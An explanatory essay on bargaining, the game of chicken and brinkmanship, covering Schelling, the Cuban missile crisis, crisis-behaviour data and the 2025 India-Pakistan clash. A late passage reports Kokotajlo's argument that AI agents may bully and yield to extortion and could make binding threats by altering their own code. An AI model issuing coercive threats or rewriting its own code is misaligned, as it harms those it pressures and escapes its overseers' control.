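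A visible difference between the sides can serve the same purpose. In another version of their game, Bigoni and colleagues made one player in each pair stronger than the other, and pairs reached an efficient agreement more often than when the players were equal. Usually the strong player yielded, and weak players were more aggressive overall. A strong player who yielded earned 35 points to the weak player's 65, whereas a weak player who yielded earned 13 to the strong player's 87. Players may have expected the strong player to yield because that outcome was less unequal. A convention therefore won't necessarily favour the stronger side.

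A convention can also arise by chance. Oprea and colleagues assigned the students' first choices at random in every round. When those choices favoured the group that was holding at the end of the previous round, that group ended up holding again about 90% of the time. When they clearly favoured the other group, each group was about equally likely to prevail.

If the sides have no convention, a mediator can toss a coin and announce which should hold. The loser knows that the winner will hold, so it does better to yield. The winner expects this, so it does better to hold. Each side averages 0 over many tosses, compared with −1/*C* in the mixed equilibrium, and they never crash. This works only if both accept the same coin. Talk without such a device may fail. Huh and Mohapatra (2025) found this in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, when language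 models exchanged messages before playing chicken.

Moving in turn also prevents a crash, provided that the second side sees the first move and knows that the first side cannot take it back. If A has already held, B must choose between −1 for yielding and −*C* for crashing, so B yields. A can foresee this, so A holds and wins. A negotiator who commits in a standoff is trying to get this advantage by moving first in a game that has no set order. The other side has the same reason to commit quickly. If both bind themselves before either sees the other's commitment, they crash, however large *C* is.

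## How does brinkmanship turn firmness into a risk that neither side controls?

A state in a standoff wants to commit itself before its opponent does, but a threat of mutual disaster is hard to believe. Suppose one nuclear power tells another to leave a city or face all-out war. If the second refuses, the first must choose between backing down and starting a war that would destroy both, and will presumably back down. The second can predict this and stay in the city.

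Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, describes a threat that avoids this difficulty. A state can take a step that makes war more likely whether or not it wants one, such as sending armed troops down a road that the other side has closed. It does not have to promise to start a war. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, the other has a good reason to row, because the boat might tip over by accident.

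Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of a risk that neither side controls. Schelling pictures the brink as a slope that gets steeper further down, rather than a cliff edge where people can decide whether to jump. People on the slope may slip despite their best efforts and drag down anyone roped to them.

A brinkmanship threat works only if the risk is real and partly outside the threatener's control, coming from sources such as false alarms, frightened officers or headstrong allies. A government gains nothing by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today, because by saying only that it "may" fight, it admits that it can still choose not to.

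A small risk can also work better than a large one, because the opponent needs time to comply and the threatener shares the danger in the meantime. If disaster were certain within a day, it might come before the opponent could withdraw. Schelling considers a 1% weekly risk of an enormous disaster roughly equivalent to steady weekly damage worth 1% of that disaster, which both sides suffer until the opponent complies.

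### Raising the risk step by step

In the strait dispute, brinkmanship might begin when one state orders its warships to follow the other's closely. The second closes a shipping lane. The first then lets its captains fire without asking the capital, and the second puts its missile crews on alert. Each step makes it more likely that a collision or a nervous gunner will start a war. After each one, both governments must decide whether to stay or yield.

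Suppose that each state would gain 10 by getting its way instead of yielding, and would lose 1,000 in a large war. If the weekly risk of war is 0.1%, a state that holds out for another week loses about 1 on average. This is worthwhile if the other state has more than a 10% chance of yielding that week. At a weekly risk of 0.5%, that chance must be above 50%. At 1%, holding out brings no net gain even if the other state is certain to yield at the end of the week. As the risk rises, one government should therefore reach its limit and give way, unless the war has already begun.

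A government that decides one week at a time can accept a total risk it would have refused at the outset. If it always believes that the other side has a 60% chance of yielding within the week, it will keep accepting a 0.5% risk of war each week. After 20 weeks, the two states will have run a 9.5% risk of war, an expected loss of about 95 for each, over a prize worth 10.

### Enough risk to work, but not too much to bear

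*Brinkmanship*, a chapter of the textbook *Games of Strategy* by Avinash Dixit and colleagues, sets out two conditions for a brinkmanship threat. The risk must be large enough to make the opponent yield (the effectiveness condition) and small enough for the threatener to bear (the acceptability condition).

The textbook illustrates both with rough payoffs for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. The United States gets −2 if the missiles stay, +1 if the Soviet Union withdraws them, and −10 if there is war. The Soviet Union gets +2 if the missiles stay. The United States does not know whether the Soviet government is "soft" and would rather withdraw than fight, or is hard-line and would rather fight. A soft government gets −4 from withdrawing and −8 from war. Let *p* be the probability that the Soviet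 government is hard-line, and *q* the probability that defiance leads to war.

A soft government that defies the threat gets −8 with probability *q* and +2 otherwise, an average of 2 − 10*q*. It withdraws if this is below −4, so the threat is effective only if

*q* > 0.6

The United States gets +1 if the government is soft and withdraws. If the government is hard-line, the United States gets −10 with probability *q* and −2 otherwise. Its average payoff from the threat is therefore

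(1 − *p*) + *p*(−2 − 8*q*)

The threat is acceptable if this is better than the −2 from leaving the missiles in place, which means that

*q* < 0.375(1 − *p*)/*p*

| Chance that the Soviet government is hard-line | Highest *q* the United States can accept | Chance of war at the smallest effective threat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 12% |
| 30% | 87.5% | 18% |
| 35% | 70% | 21% |
| 40% | 56% | No threat meets both conditions |

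When *p* is above about 38%, any risk large enough to move even a soft government is too great for the United States, which should give in. A small error in estimating a soft government's payoffs can also make a threat fail. When *p* is 35%, a threat with *q* = 0.65 meets both conditions. But if a soft government values withdrawal at −5 instead of −4, it will defy any threat with *q* below 0.7.

These payoffs make nuclear war only five times as bad for the United States as leaving the missiles in Cuba, which seems far too mild. But making war ten times as bad for both sides doesn't rule out brinkmanship. A soft Soviet government would then withdraw at any *q* above about 7%, and the United States could accept that risk as long as *p* was below about 29%. The United States would, however, have to control the risk more precisely. An overzealous commander who adds seven percentage points increases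 a planned risk of 60% by about a tenth, but doubles a planned risk of 7%.

Since Kennedy could not know any of these numbers exactly, the textbook recommends starting with a safe step and raising the risk gradually. This may reveal which side has the lower limit, but the disaster may come before either side reaches its limit. The threatener must also be able to reduce the danger quickly once the opponent complies, because an opponent that expects the danger to continue anyway gains nothing by giving in.

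### When both sides commit at once

A state might try to avoid this slow contest by binding itself outright. But its opponent can do the same, as in Schelling's example of two binding offers that cross in the post. Two AI delegates that locked in their demands simultaneously would have the same problem.

Rational bargainers can accept this danger rather than leave themselves free to concede, as the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in a 2008 model. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) takes that model as a starting point. Two bargainers have a sum to divide, and each can try, at a small cost, to commit to a demand. If both succeed and their demands together exceed the sum, both get nothing. In the main case, each still tries to commit to taking everything.

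Suppose each side can try to bind itself to taking the whole sum. Each attempt works 90% of the time, and the two split the sum equally if neither is bound. If A is bound, B gets nothing whatever it does, so B's decision matters only in the 10% of cases where A's attempt fails. B then gets everything if it is bound and half if it is not, so it should try to commit as long as the attempt costs less than 4.5% of the sum. The same reasoning applies to A. When both try, both attempts succeed and conflict follows 81% of the time, and each side gets 9.5% of the sum on average instead of half. If commitments work 99% of the time and cost almost nothing, conflict occurs 98% of the time.

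This result depends on conflict being no worse than complete surrender. In the 90% example, if each side lost more than about 6% of the sum in a conflict, B would do better not to try to commit when it expected A to try. The two would then be playing chicken over which of them gets to commit, and the prospect of a terrible deadlock would give each a reason to hold back.

Pei shows that repetition can make bargainers more moderate. In Pei's model, they divide a new sum every period, and each agreed split becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. If they make incompatible commitments, they lose only that period's sum. When the bargainers are patient and lose little by committing, the game has equilibria in which both demand half almost all the time. A buyer and a supplier may well have enough future contracts for this to work, but two states cannot count on bargaining again after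 a nuclear war.

Adding parties can make matters worse if all of them must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines bargainers who can declare in advance that they will reject anything below a chosen share. The game always has an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains if agreement must be unanimous, but it has none if a majority can approve a deal.

### Nobody can prove their resolve by talking

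States have a reason to misstate their resolve, so asking them about it is of little use. In Fearon's example, the German government could have asked Russia and Britain in July 1914 what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but even a government with no intention of fighting would have wanted to seem ready to fight.

On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier, the German state secretary had written that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning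 until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

To convince an opponent that it will stand firm, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on not backing down. These actions are convincing partly because they create a real risk of war, so a government may have to increase that risk to show its opponent that the danger is real.

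States can also disagree about who would win. In the strait dispute, fighting is worth only 20 to each side at even odds. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each values fighting at 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50. No division can give both more than 50, so neither sees a reason to settle. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view without revealing how it planned to fight.

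### Leaders who pay for backing down

Leaders can make a threat more believable by ensuring that they will suffer at home if they back down. Schelling notes that governments often make public statements before international talks to stir up opinion against any concession. Union leaders similarly persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would accept less than $2.

Firmness can turn an acceptable settlement into an unacceptable one. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) models two sides who announce demands at the same time. If the demands conflict, each side can accept the other's offer or stick to its own demand, and the further a side has to retreat, the more it loses by accepting. An aggressive demand can therefore backfire by requiring so large a retreat that the other side refuses to make it.

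In the strait, suppose one government has publicly promised to win 60% of the traffic, and loses half a point of political support for every point it falls short. If its rival demands 60%, the government can accept the remaining 40%, lose 10 points of support and end up with 30, which is better than the 20 it expects from war. If the rival demands 70%, accepting yields 30 − 15 = 15, so the government fights. Without the promise, it would have accepted the 30%. The rival may not know how much the promise has changed what the government will accept, especially if it assumes that the government cares only about the strait.

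### Does the more determined side win?

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, a 1988 paper by Robert Powell, models a crisis in which two states take turns deciding whether to escalate, and neither is sure how determined the other is. In the model, the more determined state does not always prevail, and greater determination can lower both a state's chance of prevailing and its average payoff. These results make it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest that the side most willing to risk disaster should win.

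The less resolute state can win, partly because each state acts on its beliefs about the other. Suppose A would accept a 20% total risk of war and B only 10%. If A believes that B's limit is 50%, A may give up almost immediately. B, believing that A is about to quit, may stay a little longer and win. Correcting such mistakes does not necessarily help, since Powell finds that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. If A learned B's true limit, it might decide to hold out.

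In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) defend part of the common view by showing that, in a broad class of contests in which states compete only by running a risk of war, more determined states run greater risks and do better on average. In one example, a defender values the whole of a disputed asset at 1 and can make a safe move, with a 5% risk of war, or a bold one, with a 20% risk. If war is avoided, it keeps 40% of the asset after the safe move and 75% after the bold one. A defender that values war at −2 should choose the safe move, which is worth 0.28 on average, compared with 0.20 for the bold one. The bold move is better for a more determined defender that values war at −1, at 0.40 against 0.33.

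The two conclusions probably differ because Kenkel and Schram compare determined and timid states that the opponent cannot tell apart. An opponent that knew a state was more determined could change its own behaviour. Their result is also weaker when the steps that create the risk have costs of their own, as a blockade or an airlift does. A more determined state that can carry out a limited operation at little cost may choose that safer option, while a less determined state takes a riskier one. Willingness to risk war therefore does not reliably predict who will win or how dangerous a crisis will become.

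Brinkmanship can also help two sides agree. *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* (Herrera, Macé and Núñez, 2023) was motivated by disputes such as Britain's negotiations to leave the European Union, in which Parliament rejected the agreement three times in 2019 and the deadline kept moving. In the paper's model, a new proposal arrives at random in each period and passes only if both parties accept it. A rejection always causes delay, and brinkmanship adds a small chance of a crisis that is worse for both parties than any deal or continued delay. This risk makes the parties accept a wider range of proposals, although a party that a crisis would hurt less may become more demanding.

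Whether brinkmanship is worth the danger depends on how often the parties reject proposals. Suppose each rejection has a 1% chance of causing a crisis. If the parties reject 20% of proposals, the chance of a crisis before they agree is about 0.25%. If they reject 80%, it is nearly 4%. Herrera and colleagues find that brinkmanship lowers the parties' combined welfare if they would reject more than half of all proposals without it. These are the disputes in which a negotiator is most likely to think that only an ultimatum will help. A party with less to lose from a crisis may still gain by issuing an ultimatum.

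### The Cuban missile crisis

American U-2 spy planes photographed missile sites in Cuba on 14 and 15 October 1962. President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, later known as ExComm. Its military members wanted a large air strike, but on 20 October the group voted 11 to 6 for a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on television two days later and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. *Brinkmanship* treats the blockade as a fairly safe first step that could escalate on its own.

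Kennedy never gave up the demand that the missiles leave Cuba, but he was flexible about almost everything else. He began the blockade without setting a deadline for removing them. The navy let a tanker through without boarding it and released a freighter after a brief inspection. On Friday 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday, he also demanded, in a public letter, that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey.

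Kennedy's brother Robert took the American reply to the Soviet ambassador that Saturday. The United States promised not to invade Cuba and to remove its missiles from Turkey after a few months, but the offer over Turkey would lapse if the Soviet Union mentioned it in public or linked it to Cuba. The United States asked for an answer within 12 to 24 hours. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete, so removing them would barely weaken the United States militarily. Secrecy also reduced the political damage in Turkey and at home, where congressional elections were due in November.

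The Soviet leaders were also firmer in public than in private. Khrushchev denounced the blockade as banditry and said that Soviet ships would ignore it. But the Presidium, the highest Soviet decision-making body, had decided even before Kennedy's speech not to let the crisis lead to war. It ordered the ships carrying the longer-range missiles to stop or turn back. By 25 October, it was willing to withdraw the missiles already in Cuba in return for a promise not to invade the island, though it meant to look for better terms first. The Americans knew none of this, and on Saturday they were preparing an air strike on those missiles for early the following week.

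On Sunday 28 October, Soviet radio announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw the missiles. Khrushchev seems to have decided this before Kennedy's letter reached him, so the promise over Turkey probably reinforced the decision without causing it. The two governments did not settle the remaining details until 20 November. When the Presidium dismissed Khrushchev two years later, the failure in Cuba was one of its main charges against him.

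Neither leader fully controlled what happened in between. Schelling had already warned in 1960 that a calm government can still be unpredictable in a crisis, since its decisions may depend on who is in the room, and officials with delegated authority may not choose as their leaders would have. In the Cuban crisis, such problems arose on both sides:

- **The U-2 over Cuba.** On Saturday, Soviet troops shot down an American U-2. Their commander was away from his desk, and his deputy gave the order, taking a risk that Moscow had not wanted.
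- **Cuban gunners.** Fidel Castro ordered Cuban forces to fire on all American aircraft and refused when the Soviet ambassador asked him to withdraw the order.
- **American aircraft near the Soviet Union.** Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. According to the textbook, the air force general Curtis LeMay also sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turning points without Kennedy's knowledge.
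- **The submarine.** On 27 October, near the blockade line, officers on a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo, which the American navy did not know was aboard. Three officers had to approve the launch, and only two did. A crew member later identified the third as Vasili Arkhipov.

Any of these incidents could have set off a larger exchange even if both leaders had wanted to stop. That danger also gave each side a reason to settle. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) treats the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. Its title quotes Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, speaking on the Saturday before the Soviet announcement. Kennedy put the chance that the blockade would lead to war at between one in three and one in two.

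### What repetition does to a small risk

We can infer little about how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was from its peaceful ending. Schelling compares a government that gets away with risky behaviour to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and should not conclude that the game is safe. Even after 20 peaceful endings in a row, a government could not confidently tell whether each crisis had carried a 1% or a 5% risk of catastrophe. It would survive all 20 about 82% of the time at the lower risk and about 36% of the time at the higher one.

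Small risks add up quickly. With an independent 1% risk in each crisis, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 70 crises is

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 50%

A state that wins 69 crises but suffers a catastrophe in the seventieth cannot make up the loss later, as a purchasing department with a hundred contracts could, and it may also lose its earlier gains. Reducing the risk of catastrophe in each crisis to 0.1% would lower the chance of one over 70 crises to about 7%.

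## What does the record of international crises show about firm bargaining?

Kennedy held to one demand and gave way on others, and the Cuban crisis ended peacefully, but one case cannot show whether that combination works in general. Political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of crises. Many use data from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which has catalogued more than 500 crises since 1918 and compiled case histories. The project counts a government as in crisis if it faces a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and sees a heightened chance of military hostilities.

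Scholars have long disagreed about what firmness does in a crisis. In 1976, the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models. In the deterrence model, states attack because they doubt the other side's threats, so firmer threats should make them back down. In the spiral model, each side's threats provoke the other to respond with its own, so firmness makes war more likely.

### Firm, flexible or both

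Danilovic and Clare (2021), in *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining*, tested whether firmness works better when combined with flexibility. For each crisis from 1918 to 2015 in the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset, they classified the principal parties as using only threats and coercion, only accommodation, or a mixture of the two. Because they classified both sides, they could compare pairs of strategies as well as single ones.

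War was most likely when both sides relied on firmness alone. When both combined firmness with flexibility, they tended to settle peacefully, without one side making all the concessions. Firmness alone brought no substantial advantage, whether one side relied on it or both did.

In the strait dispute, a state is firm without being cooperative if it demands 60% of the traffic and answers every proposal by sending another warship. It combines firmness with cooperation if it makes clear that it will fight for the half it already holds but also offers joint patrols. Its rival then has little to gain by pushing and an offer it can accept. Neither side needs a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

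Danilovic and Clare point out that pure coercion and pure accommodation each carry a risk. Coercion can start an unwanted war through the private information and bluffing that Fearon described. Accommodation makes war less likely, but an opponent may take it for weakness and exploit it.

*Influence Strategies, Success, and War* (Leng and Wheeler, 1979) had earlier reached a similar conclusion from twenty serious disputes of the twentieth century. It sorted the states' behaviour into four strategies. A bullying state answers resistance with ever harsher threats, while an appeasing state tries to satisfy the other's demands. A reciprocating state responds in kind, and a state that uses trial and error repeats whatever worked last time. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bully. Leng and Wheeler suggest that reciprocating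 lets the opponent save face, since a government can present a concession as its half of an exchange.

Four strategies make ten possible pairings, so twenty disputes provide an average of only two cases per pairing. Leng (1993) revisited the question in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, another statistical study of military crises. Reciprocating succeeded more often when the state had demonstrated its resolve before offering to cooperate, combined inducements with threats, and stated its intentions openly. The order may matter because an early concession can suggest that more pressure will bring more concessions, while one made after a state has stood its ground looks more like a final offer.

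Reciprocating states may also have had an easier task. Leng found that they were most often democracies that were defending the status quo or had just changed it in their own favour. A state content with half of the strait succeeds if nothing changes, while a rival that wants 60% has to make the other side concede. Some of the success Leng attributes to the strategy may therefore be due to the position of the states that used it.

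### The first moves and what follows them

Even if resolve should come before cooperation, a government still has to decide how forcefully to begin. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They recorded whether each crisis began with a violent act, whether the other state responded violently, and whether the state that started the crisis then replied with violence.

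A state faces a dilemma in its opening moves in a crisis. Using force can make its threats more believable but its promises less so, because the opponent may doubt that the state will stop once it gets its way. Restraint can make its promises more believable, but may suggest that the state is weak or unwilling to fight.

A visibly strong state seems to escape part of this dilemma. When a state's opening move was non-violent, the other side was more likely to respond without violence if the first state spent heavily on its military or had many allies. In October 2002, for example, an American delegation accused North Korea of acquiring technology to make nuclear weapons, and North Korea admitted it the next day. This pattern fits Leng's finding, since a strong state has to some extent demonstrated its resolve before the crisis begins. But strength does not always prevent a violent response.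 Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that briefly entered its airspace in November 2015.

Allies can also encourage restraint. States were more likely to answer non-violence with non-violence if they had an ally with many other allies, perhaps because such an ally doesn't want to get dragged into a war. But Beardsley and colleagues confirmed only five of the 18 predictions they tested. Even if all 18 had been false, about one would probably have passed a conventional statistical test by chance, so no single result is certain.

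Their most relevant result is that an opponent was less likely to answer a state's violence with violence when that state's stakes were high than when they were low. This contradicted their prediction, and they call the result speculative. They counted a state's stakes as high if it faced a threat of grave damage or a threat to its existence. This is broader than the deadlock cost, because a state can face such a threat from yielding as well as from fighting. In 36 crises, the actors perceived little threat, yet all three opening moves were violent. Many of the recent ones were territorial disputes in which the fighting was unlikely to spread beyond the border.

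This suggests that governments adjust to danger, much as the sides in a game of chicken hold firm less often when a crash would be worse. But when the stakes were high, opponents also copied each other less closely, and restraint was less likely to bring restraint in return. A government that softens its position in a grave crisis therefore cannot count on the other side to do the same.

*What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) followed crises beyond the opening moves. Human coders and a language model turned the ICB case histories of 475 crises into sequences of events, such as threats, troop movements and offers. Each sentence describing an event counted as one step, and the median crisis had 13 steps. Douglass and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict how many steps remained, based on which of 140 behaviours and details had occurred and how recently.

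Ultimatums and broken-off negotiations predicted a longer crisis, while mediation and offers without conditions predicted a shorter one. Retreats, surrenders and large gains of territory also predicted an early end, so a short crisis can be a violent one. The number of sentences depends partly on how much the historians wrote. Mediators may succeed because they arrive when both sides are already willing to settle, so Douglass and colleagues treat all these results as correlations only.

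They found little sign that one state de-escalates because the other has escalated. More often, the two escalated or de-escalated together. In the used-car auctions Larsen studied, by contrast, most buyers quit when a seller asked for more. A state in a crisis usually can't switch to dealing with a different neighbour, so when its opponent becomes firmer, it is more likely to become firmer too.

### Did firmness cause the wars?

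These patterns do not prove that firmness makes war more likely, because governments choose when to be firm. Suppose that firmness has no effect at all, and that war follows 10% of mild disputes and 50% of grave ones. If governments tend to be only firm in grave disputes, the results could look like this:

| | Both sides only firm | All other crises |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disputes | 2 wars in 20 crises | 8 wars in 80 crises |
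| Grave disputes | 40 wars in 80 crises | 10 wars in 20 crises |
| All disputes | 42 wars in 100 crises | 18 wars in 100 crises |

War appears more than twice as likely when both sides are only firm, although a change of strategy would not have prevented any of these wars.

In *Exogenous factors and the crisis bargaining process*, Danilovic and Clare (2023) examined whether bargaining behaviour still mattered after accounting for the balance of power, the issue in dispute and the parties' systems of government. Intransigence made crises less stable even when these conditions favoured peace, and mixed bargaining reduced the danger when they did not. This makes it less likely that circumstances alone explain the link between intransigence and instability. But no dataset records everything that leaders knew or intended, and a government that privately wants a war has little reason to be flexible.

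States also choose whom to challenge. Most leave a visibly strong rival alone, and those that challenge it anyway are likely to be unusually determined. Visible strength can therefore look useless in the crises that do occur, even if it has prevented many others. Fearon pointed out this selection effect in 1994. Beardsley and colleagues accordingly distinguish general deterrence, which keeps a crisis from starting, from immediate deterrence, which makes an opponent back down once a crisis has started.

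Suppose a firm state and a flexible state each give their rivals 100 opportunities to start a crisis. The firm state's rivals take 10, and three of these crises lead to war. The flexible state's rivals take 50, and five lead to war. Anyone who looks only at the crises will find a 30% risk of war for the firm state and 10% for the flexible one, although the firm state fought fewer wars. Crisis data therefore cannot be used to determine whether a state known to back down faces more challenges later.

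The way researchers code crises can also create a false connection between firmness and war. They usually classify a government's strategy after the crisis, and knowing that war followed may lead them to pay more attention to threats than to offers. Some offers also remain secret for years, as Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey did. A researcher using only the public record would have coded the United States as firmer than it was.

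Even a coder who ignored the outcome could misjudge the effect of firmness, because wars cut negotiations short. Suppose that in 20 of 100 identical crises, a naval collision starts a war in the first week, and that in the other 80, both governments make an offer in the second week. The coder would record both sides as only firm in the 20 crises that ended in war, and as also flexible in the 80 that did not. This would happen even if the offers did nothing to prevent war.

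Wars are also so rare that any estimate of the risk is imprecise. If both sides were firm in only 20 crises and six of those led to war, the true risk could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the record contains no example of the deadlock that a nuclear power most needs to avoid.

The newer studies all used the same ICB data, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Danilovic and Clare, Beardsley and colleagues, and Douglass and colleagues all have chapters on this work in Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James's *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (2026). If the ICB case histories omit private offers, all three teams may have missed those offers.

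The finding that mutual firmness often accompanies war is fairly secure as a description, since it covers almost a century and holds when Danilovic and Clare consider the parties' circumstances. The finding that firmness alone brings no substantial advantage within a crisis is also fairly secure. A government is likely to rely on threats alone when it expects its rival to give way, which should make firmness look more successful than it is. Firmness in the gravest disputes creates the opposite bias, but if firmness reliably made opponents yield, the record ought to show some advantage.

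Leng's advice to show resolve before cooperating is less certain, although Beardsley and colleagues' result about strong states gives it some support. Two governments close to war may often have been able to avoid it by adding a concession, but this is the weakest inference because these studies cannot separate the effect of the concession from the conditions that made both governments willing to offer one.

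### India and Pakistan in May 2025

A detailed account of one crisis can show how the parties understood each other's moves, which a table of outcomes cannot. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack. Pakistan denied this and called the attack a false-flag operation. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed states then exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May.

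India combined firmness with restraint from the start, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment by an American think tank. Two of India's targets were in cities in the Pakistani heartland that many observers had thought too sensitive to hit, but it avoided military targets and described its strikes as "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Pakistan still responded, and its forces apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Over the four days, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, both for the first time.

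Both governments tried to limit the escalation, but the other side's choices sometimes surprised them, and each probably saw some replies as escalation rather than proportionate responses. Such differences in perception can compound quickly. If each side tries to match the last strike, but the other side experiences the reply as one and a half times as heavy, the fourth reply will be about five times as heavy as the original strike.

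*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former diplomats and military personnel. Both sides believed that they could control escalation and that neither had much reason to use nuclear weapons first. McClafferty argues that this confidence encouraged them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. Unlike states engaged in brinkmanship, they apparently took larger steps because they thought the risk was under control.

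Low stakes may have had a similar effect in the border clashes that Beardsley and colleagues studied, since nobody expected those clashes to become a total war. In 2025, the potential loss was enormous, and each side seems to have relied on the other's fear of it. The interviews show what people believed, or at least what they remembered believing after the crisis had ended without disaster, but they cannot establish that the escalation was under control.

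The two countries' directors-general of military operations agreed on the ceasefire over a hotline, after diplomacy in which the United States played a major part. Both governments then declared victory. According to McClafferty, outside mediation, measures such as the hotline, and face-saving accounts of the outcome were important in ending the crisis. Leng and Wheeler had also emphasised saving face, and neither government had to present the ceasefire as a surrender. But threats, restraint, mediation and nuclear weapons were all present, so the case cannot show how much each contributed.

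The India-Pakistan crisis also shows how difficult such crises are to code. McClafferty found that Indians and Pakistanis disagreed about when it had begun. A researcher who accepts India's account will record the Pahalgam attack as the first violent act and India's strikes of 7 May as the response, while one who starts with the strikes will record India as the first to use violence and Pakistan as responding.

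## Does yielding more as the stakes rise invite more threats?

The main objection to yielding more as deadlock becomes more damaging is that it may invite more threats. If a party concedes more when it has more to lose, an opponent can win concessions by making deadlock worse for it. Crisis records don't settle whether governments known to back down face more challenges.

In the strait dispute, raising a state's losses from war from 30 to 45 lowers the smallest share of the traffic it will accept from 20% to 5%. A rival could do this by installing missiles that can reach the state's main port, and gain up to 15 points without fighting. Criminals use the same method when they encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom, since the hospital could have ignored them without harm before the attack.

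In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who judge every option purely by its consequences are bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat. Reputation usually restrains the cowardice. Even a purely calculating child will refuse to hand over lunch money if paying today means paying every day. But the agent will still yield if the threatened loss is large enough to outweigh all the bullying that might follow. If so, extortion works best when the stakes are highest. Kokotajlo also expects AI systems to make binding threats more easily than people can, because they could alter their own code.

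### Why a costlier war can be more likely

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, turn the objection into a model. Two players each hold part of a territory. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to claim a larger share. A claim is an order to the army to move in, and the player cannot withdraw it. Three rules determine what happens next:

- If neither player makes a claim, each keeps what it has.
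- If only one makes a claim, the other sees it and either concedes or fights.
- If both make claims, they fight.

The winner of a fight takes the whole territory, and both players suffer losses from the conflict. A player that claims alone may have a better chance of winning because it moved first. Making a claim also brings separate penalties, such as sanctions or lost goodwill, and each player knows only how large its own penalties would be.

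A player that makes a claim asks for the most the other would give up without a fight. In the strait, a lone challenger can claim 80% if a war would do damage worth 30 to each state. If the damage would be 50, fighting is worth nothing, so the challenger can claim everything.

The table shows the results for the strait. The calculations assume that moving first brings no military advantage, that each additional share of the traffic is equally valuable, and that what each state loses by making a claim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The probabilities are for the equilibrium in which both states follow the same strategy.

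| Cost of war to each state | Largest claim the other will concede | Chance that each state makes a claim | Chance of war | Average loss from war to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| 30 | 80% | 23% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 33% | 11% | 5.6 |
| 90 | 100% | 26% | 7% | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 2.1 |

Raising the damage a war would do has two effects. It discourages claims by making a clash between two challengers worse, but it also encourages them by letting a lone challenger take more. The second effect is stronger until the other side would rather surrender the whole strait than fight. After that, a lone challenger can't take any more, so raising the damage further only discourages claims. The average loss keeps rising a little longer because each war does more damage.

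Baliga and Sjöström prove that, between two equal players, the chance of war peaks when the cost of conflict, as a share of the territory's value, and the first-mover advantage add up to one half. If moving first raised a state's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the chance of war over the strait would peak at a cost of 40 percent of the strait's value.

They suggest that this reasoning may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. Khrushchev, for example, helped the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently because he was convinced the United States would accept a fait accompli rather than risk a major war. They also describe how two countries' claims can conflict. From 1958, Chinese and Indian forces both pushed into mountainous border country that had been mostly unoccupied. Neither government wanted a war, but neither could back down, and they fought one in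 1962.

The model supports only part of the objection. Costlier conflict invites larger demands, but a nuclear war would cost far more than half the value of almost any disputed territory, and in that range a higher cost makes war less likely. The danger is surrender. In the last row of the table, each state has about a 4% chance of losing the entire strait without a fight. At that cost, the example also has equilibria in which only one state ever makes a claim, as in the game of chicken.

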